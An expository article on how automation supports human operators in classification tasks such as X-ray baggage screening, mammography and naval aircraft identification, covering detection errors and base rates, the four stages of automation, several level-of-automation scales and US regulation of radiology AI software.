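# Levels and Types of Autonomy for Supporting Human Operators in a Classification Task

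## Classification tasks and the operators who perform them

A classification task involves assigning each item in a series to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a security officer judges whether an X-rayed bag holds a weapon, a radiologist judges whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer, and the crew in a warship's command centre judges whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. The operator makes the judgment, or oversees a machine that makes it, and is responsible for the result. Machines can help by marking a suspicious spot in an image, estimating a probability, proposing a label or classifying some items on their own. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, describe this help by its type, level and degree, and run experiments to test how it affects accuracy and the operator.

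Many of these tasks require a yes-or-no decision. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) treat diagnosing cancer, searching luggage for explosives and judging whether a plane intends to attack a ship as the same process. A person, a device or both assess the evidence, then choose between two answers. They acknowledge that some diagnoses involve half a dozen alternatives or more, but the two-way case is still the natural place to start because the same few measures apply to it in every field.

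### From first look to recorded result

Airport screeners search artificially coloured X-ray images. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard colour scheme. Orange marks materials of low atomic number, which include most explosives but also food and fabric; blue marks metals; green marks materials in between; and black marks regions too dense for X-rays to penetrate. Because the rays pass through every object in their path, the contents of a bag appear on top of one another, and the colour of an overlap reflects the average of the materials. A knife behind something organic may therefore appear green, the colour that usually signals the least danger.

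Screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image before clearing or rejecting the bag, and a rejected bag is usually searched by hand. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners reject bags not only when they see a weapon but also when the contents overlap so heavily that they cannot rule one out. The screener's label is thus closer to "needs a search" than to "contains a prohibited item".

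In those six seconds the screener has to both search the image and decide, and can fail at either. Eye-tracking lets researchers tell whether a screener who missed a weapon never looked at it or looked at it without recognising it. In an early study by McCarley and colleagues, which Donnelly and colleagues review, practice made people better at identifying a target but no more likely to look at it. A machine that draws a frame around part of the image helps mainly with the search, which practice seems to improve little.

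Mammography is slower and involves more people. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at a Swedish screening centre. In the half of the trial without AI, one radiologist examined two views of each breast, and a second read the same images with access to the first one's assessment. If the findings were difficult or equivocal, the readers could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. They could also ask for new images if the quality was poor. The recorded result was either "no suspicion of malignancy" or a recall for further examination. Among 40,024 women, this procedure took 83,231 readings and produced 817 recalls, 203 of which led to a diagnosis of cancer.

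In naval command and control, the item being classified keeps changing. De Greef and Arciszewski's *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes how a ship's crew and its software first combine sensor readings over time into a "track", the on-screen representation of an outside aircraft or vessel. The crew then determines what type of platform the track is, and after that whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. Naval usage calls the first step classification and the second identification, but both are classification tasks in the general sense. The evidence includes height, speed, manoeuvres, formation and whether the track keeps to a recognised air or sea lane. Because an aircraft can leave its lane at any moment, the crew must keep watching after it has chosen a label. The crew also has a deadline, since a track that is still unidentified at a certain distance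 from the ship becomes a safety problem.

Operators in these jobs differ in how much they learn about their mistakes. A hand search soon shows whether a rejected bag was harmless, but nobody opens the bags that the screener cleared. Radiologists can learn of some misses months later, when a woman they had cleared develops symptoms. De Greef and Arciszewski note that real-world settings often lack any objective record for judging the crew. To compensate, many airports project stored images of weapons onto the X-ray pictures of real bags, a practice that *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines. The projected images give screeners the frequent feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and let the airport measure screeners' performance.

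### Four outcomes and a threshold

An item is either a target or harmless, and the operator either stops it or clears it, so there are four possible outcomes. A **hit** is a target that the operator stops, such as a bag with a knife that a screener catches. A **miss** is a target that the operator clears. A **false alarm** is a harmless item that the operator stops, and a **correct rejection** is a harmless item that the operator clears. The hit rate is the share of targets that the operator stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the operator stops. The **base rate** is the share of all items that are targets.

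Even competent, attentive operators make errors, because the evidence for the two categories overlaps. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified example of glaucoma, an eye disease often accompanied by high pressure in the eye. Suppose that healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Any reading between 10 and 40 could then come from either. The doctor has to pick a pressure, say 30, at or above which to answer "disease". This is the **decision threshold**, the strength of evidence at which a judge switches from one label to the other.

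Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. In a breast cancer illustration by Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly suspects 20 of every 100 healthy women. With the same ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, a radiologist who uses a more lenient threshold of 2% catches 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly suspects 50 of every 100 healthy women.

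That underlying ability is **sensitivity**: how well a judge, human or machine, separates the two categories, regardless of any bias toward either answer. For example, a radiologist might look at pairs of mammograms, one from a woman with cancer and one from a woman without, and say which is which. Someone who is guessing would be right half the time, and a perfect judge would always be right. Medical authors instead use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 73.8% for double reading without AI in the full Swedish trial, meaning that screening caught 73.8% of the cancers. Their specificity of 98.5% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

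The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of error is. Swets and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, the threshold should be stricter when targets are rare and more lenient when catching them is very important. These considerations conflict at a checkpoint, because bombs are extremely rare but missing one is catastrophic. Without instructions on how strict to be, people seem to become stricter when targets are rare. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite experiments in which both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell when targets became rare, as they would under a stricter threshold. Instructions can have the opposite effect. Sterchi and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners sometimes decided as usual and sometimes followed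 an instruction to reject bags more freely. Eye-tracking indicated that the instruction changed how the screeners decided but not how well they searched.

### An invented checkpoint

At a hypothetical checkpoint, 100 of 10,000 bags contain a prohibited item, so the base rate is 1%. A screener working alone finds 80% of the prohibited items and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless bags.

| Screener alone | Stopped | Cleared | Total |
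|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited item | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Harmless bag | 990 false alarms | 8,910 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

A machine working alone on the same bags finds 90% of the prohibited items and also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless bags.

| Machine alone | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited item | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
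| Harmless bag | 990 false alarms | 8,910 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The machine has higher sensitivity than the screener because it catches more targets at the same false-alarm rate. If it had also raised more false alarms, the extra hits could have come from a more lenient threshold instead. It classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 bags correctly, a reliability of 90%, but only 90 of the 1,080 bags it flags contain a target, or about 8%.

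A machine that finds 90% of prohibited items can be right in only 8% of its alarms because the two percentages have different denominators. The hit rate is a share of the 100 bags with a prohibited item, whereas the 8% is a share of all the bags that the machine flags. Most of the flagged bags are harmless, since the machine flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 990, and only 90 bags with a prohibited item.

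The same result follows from the odds. Before the machine examines a bag, the odds that it holds a prohibited item are 1 to 99. The machine flags 90% of bags with such an item and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. One flagged bag in twelve therefore holds a prohibited item, compared with one in a hundred among all bags. Officers who searched 1,080 bags at random would expect to find about 11 prohibited items, but they find 90 by searching the 1,080 flagged bags. Only about one unflagged bag in 900 contains a prohibited item.

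With a higher base rate, the same machine's alarms would be right much more often. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated a subway checkpoint with an aid whose hit and false-alarm rates, in one condition, match those of the invented machine. Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images, and 27 of every 34 "Danger" messages (79%) were right. Anyone applying laboratory results to a real checkpoint has to allow for the difference in base rate, because participants in such a study use an aid whose alarms are usually right.

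Real base rates can be far lower than 1%. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025) counted 6,678 firearms at airport checkpoints in 2024, or 7.4 per million travellers (Wood, 2025). If each traveller carried one bag and the hypothetical machine looked only for guns, about one in 15,000 of its flags would be correct. This figure does not estimate the rate at any actual checkpoint, because the count excludes guns that officers missed and other kinds of prohibited items.

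Even when the base rate is low, a low false-alarm rate can keep false alarms from overwhelming the operator. In the Swedish mammography trial, fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, yet about a quarter of the recalls made without AI were correct, three times the share of the invented machine's flags. The radiologists' recalls were correct more often, despite a lower hit rate, because they wrongly recalled only 1.5% of healthy women, while the machine flags 10% of harmless bags.

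Overall reliability does not show any of this. A machine that never flagged anything would be correct for 9,900 of the 10,000 bags, a reliability of 99%, but would miss all 100 that should be flagged.

### Automation and autonomy

Much later work builds on the definition of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). It covers any device or system that partly or fully does something a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. At the checkpoint, a machine that only draws a frame around a dark shape therefore counts as automation, even though the screener makes every decision. The definition also includes functions that no person has ever performed, as long as a person conceivably could. An earlier definition by Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), quoted in the National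 Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), covers only functions that a human previously carried out, so what counts as automation under it changes with time.

There is less agreement about autonomy. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, found that some authors use "automation" and "autonomy" interchangeably, while others place them on a single scale with autonomy at the top. They propose separating the terms, using automation to describe how tasks are divided between human and machine, and autonomy to describe how much freedom the machine has in doing its part. In their example, a medical program becomes more automated if it goes from suggesting several diagnoses to choosing one and ordering the medication, and more autonomous if it goes from using fixed rules and a closed set of data to learning from past cases and drawing on outside sources.

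The National Academies' glossary contains both usages. Its entry for automation equates "fully automated" with "autonomous", but its entry for autonomy requires a capacity to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A fixed rule that diverts every bag with a large black region to the search table, with no screener involved, would be autonomous under the first entry but not the second.

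For an operator who is responsible for the result, the practical issue is whose approval a decision needs. Autonomy in this sense is the machine's freedom to choose and act without a person's approval, which many sources call a high level of automation. A crude rule that diverts bags on its own has considerable autonomy, while a sophisticated image-recognition system that can only suggest a label to the screener has almost none, even if it handles unfamiliar objects well.

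Three further terms describe how a machine and an operator share a task. The type of automation is the step the machine performs, which can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. The level of automation is how much of a step the machine performs and how much authority it has over that step. The degree of automation is the machine's total share of the task, counting the steps it performs and its level at each.

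## Types of automation: which step of the task the machine performs

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four types. An existing ten-level scale described how far a machine takes over choosing and carrying out an action, but it barely covered machines that only gather or interpret data. To include those machines, the three researchers started from a simple model of how people handle information. A person takes in data through the senses, works out what the data mean, decides what to do and then acts. A machine can perform a counterpart of each step: **information acquisition**, **information analysis**, **decision selection** and **action implementation**. One system may automate all four, each to a different extent.

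The type of automation depends on which part of the operator's work the machine takes over, not on what the machine does internally. Software that draws a frame around a suspicious shape has to analyse the image to find it, but the frame only shows the screener where to look. The screener still has to work out what the shape is and whether to stop the bag, so the frame is a form of acquisition automation.

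Suppose one of the 100 prohibited items at the invented checkpoint is a folding knife behind a block of cheese. The overlap looks a harmless green on the screen. A machine could help the screener with this bag at any of the four steps.

### Acquiring information

Acquisition automation senses some part of the physical world and registers data that the operator can examine. In its simplest form, it moves a sensor. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of air traffic radar, which sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern in civilian use but may lock on to a detected target in military use. More advanced forms organise the incoming data, for instance by listing aircraft in order of priority, or highlight the part that may need attention.

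The X-ray machine at the checkpoint already automates acquisition, since it replaces opening the bag and looking inside. Software can add a frame around the green overlap and, if screeners work from a shared queue of images, move this bag's image to the front. The frame helps the screener look at the knife more than it helps them recognise it.

Acquisition automation fails when it delivers poor data or directs attention to the wrong place. For example, the software might frame a phone charger but not the knife. A screener who has only about six seconds for the image and spends four of them on the charger has little time left for the rest of the bag.

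### Highlighting and filtering

Ordering and highlighting leave the original data in view, but filtering may hide some of it because the machine brings only selected items to the operator's attention. Parasuraman and colleagues place all three operations within acquisition but warn that highlighting and filtering can affect human performance differently, particularly when the automation is unreliable.

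The invented machine fails to flag 10 of the 100 bags with a prohibited item. If it only highlights, the ten bags still appear on the screen, and a screener who finds 80% of prohibited items would catch eight of them. If it filters, so that the screener sees only flagged bags, all ten go through. The figure of eight is optimistic because it assumes that the screener searches unflagged bags as carefully as before and that the items the machine misses are no harder than average for a person to find.

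Filtering is attractive because the screener would examine 1,080 images instead of 10,000, a reduction of 89%. With highlighting, the screener would still examine all 10,000, though each may take less time.

Software can also filter within a single image, for example by fading everything except the region it flags as suspicious. This would remove distracting clutter, but it could also hide evidence of the software's mistakes. A screener who sees the full image can tell that the flagged object is a charger, or notice a blade outside the flagged region.

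When a machine filters information within an image, the screener still decides whether to clear the bag, but when it filters out whole bags, they go through without a screener seeing them. In a classification task, a machine that removes cases from the operator's view therefore also selects and carries out a decision about them, even if its designers describe it as a way of managing information.

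Operators cannot always check the machine's output by looking at the data themselves. A screener can have a suspicious bag opened within minutes, but a radiologist often cannot tell from a mammogram whether the software has marked a spot correctly. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a 2026 decision by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on this issue. A petitioner had argued that radiologists would readily notice changes in the software's performance by examining the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that in screening mammography a physician may need a biopsy to distinguish a correct alarm from a false one.

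### Analysing information

Analysis automation draws inferences from data that a person or machine has already acquired. It may project the data forward in time, as when a cockpit display shows the expected course of a nearby aircraft, or combine several variables into one value. The output is a prediction, an estimate or a summary, and the operator still has to decide what to do.

At the checkpoint, analysis software might combine the shape, density and colour of the green overlap and report an 8% chance that the bag holds a prohibited item. This helps a screener who looks straight at the knife but mistakes it for part of the food. Software that estimates an aircraft's type could help a naval crew in the same way.

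An analysis can be wrong even when the data are good. Suppose a developer tests the invented machine at the 30% base rate of Zhou's simulation, where 79% of its flags are right, and programs it to display "79%" beside every flag. At the checkpoint, only about 8% of its flags are right, so the display overstates the danger almost tenfold. The software still separates dangerous bags from harmless ones as well as it did in the test, but the probability it displays is wrong. A screener could not discover the error from any single image. Someone would have to compare the displayed figures with the results of many searches.

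### Selecting a decision and carrying it out

Decision automation takes an assessment of the situation and selects one or more options. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of expert systems, which apply rules of the form "if these conditions hold, choose this". At the checkpoint, the options are "stop" and "clear". The machine may recommend one of them or impose it, but these are different levels of automation, not different types.

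The machine can make a bad decision even if it estimates the danger correctly. Its designers may have set it to stop any bag with at least a 5% chance of containing a prohibited item. If the police then warn the airport of a planned attack, bags with a 2% chance may be worth searching too, but the software would keep clearing them until somebody changed the setting.

Action automation carries out a choice that a person or machine has already made, and typically replaces the operator's hand or voice. In air traffic control, for example, a controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can do so with one key press. At the checkpoint, the conveyor responds to the answer "stop" by pushing the bag onto the lane for hand searches. If the conveyor miscounts the bags, it may divert the bag behind the one containing the knife. It may also carry out a mistaken decision before anyone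 has time to object. Diverting a harmless bag delays the traveller by a few minutes, but if the conveyor releases a bag by mistake, the traveller may already have walked away with it.

A machine can automate some steps more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a system for intercepting ballistic missiles that had high automation of acquisition, analysis and decision selection but left the action to a person. Many checkpoints could do the reverse. A screener would examine a plain X-ray image, judge it without help and press a button, and the conveyor would carry out the decision.

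### Where a score becomes a decision

A machine that proposes a label for an item is hard to place in this scheme. The message "prohibited item" might seem to be the result of an analysis, since it describes the contents of the bag, or a decision, since the machine has chosen one of two answers.

According to Parasuraman and colleagues, decision automation differs from analysis automation because it has to make assumptions, stated or unstated, about how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Estimating a probability counts as analysis because the accuracy of an estimate, such as an 8% chance of a prohibited item, doesn't depend on how much harm the item could do. Turning the 8% into "stop" or "clear" requires a threshold, and setting the threshold requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

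The invented checkpoint shows how a label can contain such an assumption without anyone having written it down. Let a wasted hand search cost one unit and a missed item cost *M* units. If the chance that a bag holds a prohibited item is *p*, the expected cost of clearing the bag is *p* × *M*, and the expected cost of stopping it is 1 − *p*. Stopping the bag is the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > 1 / *M*.

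The left side is the odds that the bag holds a prohibited item. For a flagged bag the odds are 1 to 11, so a search is worthwhile if a miss is worse than 11 wasted searches. For an unflagged bag the odds are 1 to 891, so a search is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 891 wasted searches. A machine that labels every flagged bag "stop" and every other bag "clear" therefore suits an airport that considers one miss as bad as some number of wasted searches between 11 and 891. If the airport's number is lower, it should not search even the flagged bags, and if it is higher, it should search every bag.

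Two airports could thus accept the same probabilities and still want different labels. Each can apply its own threshold if the software displays the probability. If it displays only the label, the developer has already applied a threshold, and the screener cannot tell from the label whether a bag was just over it or almost certainly holds a gun.

Thresholds can also be less obvious. A display that prints the probability in red above 5% and in green below it gives the screener both a number and a recommendation. Even drawing a frame requires a threshold, because the software must determine whether a shape is suspicious enough to mark. A needless frame takes a second or two of the screener's attention, while a needless "stop" causes an unnecessary hand search and delays a traveller, so a developer can reasonably draw frames on much weaker evidence than would justify stopping the bag.

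In many classification tasks, describing an item and deciding what to do about it seem to be the same step, because each label has one fixed response. Screeners stop bags that they judge dangerous and clear the others, so the label "prohibited item" always leads to stopping the bag. A warship's crew has more choice. After software applies a threshold and labels an aircraft "hostile", the crew must still decide whether to watch it, warn it or fire at it.

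Even at the checkpoint, the messages "prohibited item" and "stop the bag" differ slightly in meaning. Eleven of every twelve flagged bags are harmless, so "prohibited item" is usually a false description, while "stop the bag" may be good advice every time. Some experiments test whether operators respond differently to such descriptions than to recommendations.

A label that the machine produces with its own threshold is best treated as decision automation, even if the operator can reject it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, classify such systems in much the same way. They reviewed 37 user studies of AI that helps people analyse data and make decisions, and found that many of the systems completed the whole analysis and left the user only to accept or reject a recommendation. They criticise the researchers for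 assuming that users wanted this kind of help. They argue that designers should first find out which steps of a task are difficult and then choose how far to automate each one.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises vague claims that a system keeps a "human in the loop" and offers a simpler division. It separates automated monitoring, which provides information that the machine has selected, from automated action, which provides directives. It treats information as passive and directives as active by default. This division distinguishes a probability on a screen from a conveyor that diverts bags. It fits a proposed label less well, because "stop" is a directive, yet nothing happens to the bag if the screener ignores it. Whether the output takes effect without the operator depends on the machine's authority, which is separate in the four-stage model from the step the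 machine performs.

### The US classes of medical imaging software

American regulators make similar distinctions when deciding what evidence makers of radiology software must provide. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, separately defines software that detects, diagnoses, does both or sorts cases by urgency. The abbreviations in the table begin with "CAD", for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The regulations do not mention the four-stage model, so the last column is an interpretation.

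| Class | What the clinician receives | Limits on the software | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks on parts of an image that may be abnormal | Not for triage or recommending a diagnosis | Acquisition, by highlighting |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Information on how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | Clinician makes the diagnostic and treatment decisions | Analysis |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Does not replace the clinician's full review | Acquisition and analysis |
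| Triage (CADt) | Notice that an urgent image is waiting | May not mark a location or remove cases from the queue | Acquisition, by ordering |

Another class of systems automates acquisition in the most literal sense, by helping the operator obtain a better image. These systems analyse the scanner's output and give the operator feedback on its quality.

The triage rules allow software to reorder the queue but not to filter images out of it. The usual reading procedure remains the default for every image, so a patient whose urgent condition the software misses still gets a reading at the normal time. Some products do less than the rules allow. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes records of FDA clearances, lists Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which looks for fluid or air around the lungs in chest X-rays. It flags images on the radiologist's workstation but does not change their order, send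 an alert or point to any part of an image.

The evidence manufacturers must provide depends on the kind of help their software gives. For detection and diagnosis software, they must show that clinicians perform better with it than without it. For triage software, they must show that the triage is effective, for example that clinicians reach urgent images sooner. A triage program could meet this requirement without improving anyone's ability to recognise disease.

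All these classes belong to the FDA's class II, the middle of its three risk categories. Manufacturers normally need a "510(k)" clearance, which requires showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA received a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt software in all four classes in the table from this requirement under certain conditions.

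The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports that one of its reasons was that detection and diagnosis are different tasks and need different methods of evaluation. A detection program must find suspicious places in an image, whereas a diagnosis program may only have to score a place the user has already chosen. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The FDA also noted that, over several years, it had put every application under one of the product codes on hold, each time partly because of deficient performance tests or results. Many of the applicants had already obtained clearance for similar software.

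The four classes therefore still require review, and manufacturers continue to use them. Carey counted at least 255 radiology AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025. Clearances reported since the refusal include a program that detects and locates abnormalities in chest X-rays (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*) and a triage program for nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

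None of the four definitions allows the software to make the final classification, but European regulation has allowed this in at least one case. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara obtained certification covering 32 countries in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screening examinations without direct review by a radiologist. For the examinations it reports as normal, the software selects the decision and carries it out.

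The FDA is considering a more general way to describe what software does. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). One of the paper's two risk scales measures how independently a function acts (Innolitics, 2026). It runs from information that does not direct the user, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A probability and a recommendation would fall at different points on this scale, even though the clinician makes the final choice in both cases. The paper proposes no policy changes.

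### Overlap between the stages

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that their four stages greatly simplify human cognition. The stages overlap in time and depend on one another, and people often cycle through them. For example, a screener who half-recognises a blade looks at the same spot again, so a tentative analysis guides further acquisition. The researchers wanted a practical basis for choosing what to automate, not a theory of how the mind works.

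The steps also overlap in what the machine provides. If the invented machine draws a frame on every bag it flags, the frame shows the screener where to look, but it also indicates that the chance of a prohibited item is about 8%, up from 1% before the flag. A screener who has learned this from experience can use the frame as a crude probability, and one who stops every framed bag is using it as a decision. Similarly, a radiologist who receives an urgent notice from triage software knows that the software has found something suspicious in the scan, even though it has marked nothing on the image.

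## Levels of automation: how much authority the machine has at a step

When the hypothetical machine labels a bag "stop", the airport must still decide what effect the label has. The screener may be free to ignore it, the conveyor may send the bag to the search table only after the screener approves, or the bag may get there before anyone has read the label. The machine selects a decision in all three cases, but its level of automation, meaning its authority over the result, differs. Researchers usually describe these levels with a numbered scale.

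### The ten-level scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000. The table below paraphrases their version, which Cummings (2014) reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*

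The two answers "stop" and "clear" cannot show every level, because a machine cannot narrow two options down to a few. Suppose instead that the screener must assign each bag to one of five categories (gun, blade, explosive, other banned item or harmless), each with its own lane on the conveyor. The table uses the bag with a folding knife behind a block of cheese.

| Level | What the machine does | At the checkpoint |
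|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The screener judges a plain X-ray image and steers the bag |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows all five labels |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only "blade" and "harmless" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "blade", and the screener steers the bag |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The conveyor moves the bag when the screener presses "approve" |
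| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The conveyor moves the bag after four seconds unless the screener presses "cancel" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The conveyor moves the bag, and a message reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The screener can look up where the bag went |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the machine decides to | The screener learns only of the bags that the software chooses to report |
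| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The software sorts every bag, and no screener has a role |

Up to level 4, the machine does more and more of the work of listing and choosing options, but it cannot move a bag. At level 5 it can move a bag if the screener approves. The screener can prevent a mistake at both level 5 and level 6, but if the screener does nothing, the bag waits and the queue grows at level 5, while at level 6 the bag goes wherever the machine sends it. If the screener never intervened at level 6, the machine would clear ten prohibited items and send 990 harmless bags to be searched in every 10,000. Engineers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception".

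The scale does not specify how long the screener has to veto the machine's decision at level 6. Screeners often need about six seconds for an image, so a four-second limit would expire before many of them had finished searching, and level 6 would work much like level 7. With a one-minute limit, the screener would nearly always answer first, as at level 5.

From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. Being told promptly helps only if someone can still undo the action, which may be impossible once the conveyor has released a knife.

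A machine can also have different authority over different labels. An airport might let it stop bags at level 7 but only suggest clearing them, at level 4, because a needless search takes a few minutes, while a missed weapon could kill people. This is cautious, but it saves little labour. The invented machine flags 1,080 bags in 10,000, so screeners would still have to examine the other 8,920. The breast screening software certified in Europe in 2026 works the opposite way, acting alone only on examinations it finds normal, which make up most of the work.

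*Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a 2003 paper by the NASA engineers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, points out that levels 2 to 4 of the scale concern who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the machine executes it. The scale therefore has no level for a checkpoint where the screener judges each bag without help and the conveyor does all the moving. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this problem by giving each of the four stages its own level, while other researchers redesigned the levels themselves.

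### Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, distinguish four functions. **Monitoring** is scanning displays to perceive the system's state, **generating** is formulating options or strategies, **selecting** is choosing one, and **implementing** is carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber assign each function to the human, the computer or both. This allows 81 combinations, of which they use ten. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list the ten as follows.

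| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
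| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The checkpoint with an unaided screener and an automatic conveyor is at or near batch processing. In a rigid system, the software would draw up a short list of labels and the screener would have to pick from it.

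The computer can do less of a particular function at a higher-numbered level. From blended decision making to the rigid system, for example, the computer takes over generating options, but selecting one goes back to the human. The taxonomy also omits details found in the ten-level scale, such as whether the machine needs approval and what it reports afterwards.

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels with 30 university students in a simulation. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they got there. The students received a reward for each box they eliminated and a penalty for each one that reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy for choosing which to eliminate first.

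The students performed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments and left the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions to measure **situation awareness**, the operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

Help with implementing actions had the clearest benefit while the automation worked. Students dealt with considerably more boxes under action support and batch processing than under manual control. Performance was significantly lower when student and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Who selected the option made little difference to performance.

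Higher levels did well, though, at preventing missed deadlines. The most boxes reached the centre under manual control, and the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making. A designer who wanted to maximise completed work would therefore choose a lower level than one who wanted to minimise missed deadlines.

When the automation failed, students who had been working under batch processing or automated decision making recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes. Both levels let students queue boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that those who were thinking about future boxes ignored the present state of the system. The kind of help that improved normal performance most could therefore also make a failure harder to handle.

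Students had better situation awareness, meaning they understood the priorities and status of their tasks better, when the computer selected options or shared in selecting them. Full automation was among the better levels. This result is more surprising because it fits poorly with the idea that people lose track of a process when a machine runs it. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students had less to do and so had more time to take in the display. Ten minutes may also have been too short for the students to get bored.

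The students could see what each box was and only had to decide which to deal with first, whereas a baggage screener often cannot tell what an object is. The experiment is better evidence about workload and recovery than about classification accuracy, and 30 people is a small sample for comparing ten levels.

### NASA's eight levels

Proud and his colleagues wanted a scale they could use during design. They were developing a prototype program to help manage the flight of a crewed spacecraft and had to decide how autonomous each of the program's functions should be. They wrote a separate eight-level scale for each step in the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which closely matches the four stages. The table shortens their descriptions.

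| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human gathers all data | Human analyses | Human ranks options | Human acts |
| 2 | Computer is a backup | Computer is a backup | Computer is a tool | Computer is a backup |
| 3 | Computer shows all data unfiltered | Computer analyses, human backs it up and interprets | Both rank, human's ranking counts first | Computer acts after approval |
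| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights some | Computer analyses, human interprets | Both rank, computer's ranking counts first | Computer acts after a fixed time for a veto |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered data | Computer interprets, human is a backup | Computer ranks and shows all results with reasons | Computer acts after a time for a veto that depends on context |
| 6 | Computer filters and prioritises what it shows | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a reduced list with reasons | Computer acts, informs the human and allows an override |
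| 7 | Computer shows only that it is running | Computer shows results only in programmed contexts | Computer shows a reduced list without reasons | Computer acts, informs the human if context requires and allows an override |
| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer allows no intervention |

A system can now have a different level at each step. The unaided screener with an automatic conveyor might be at level 3 for observing, level 1 for orienting and deciding, and level 3 for acting. Software that framed suspicious shapes would raise observing to level 4. Software that showed only the framed regions would raise it to at least level 5, so filtering counts as stronger automation than highlighting on this scale.

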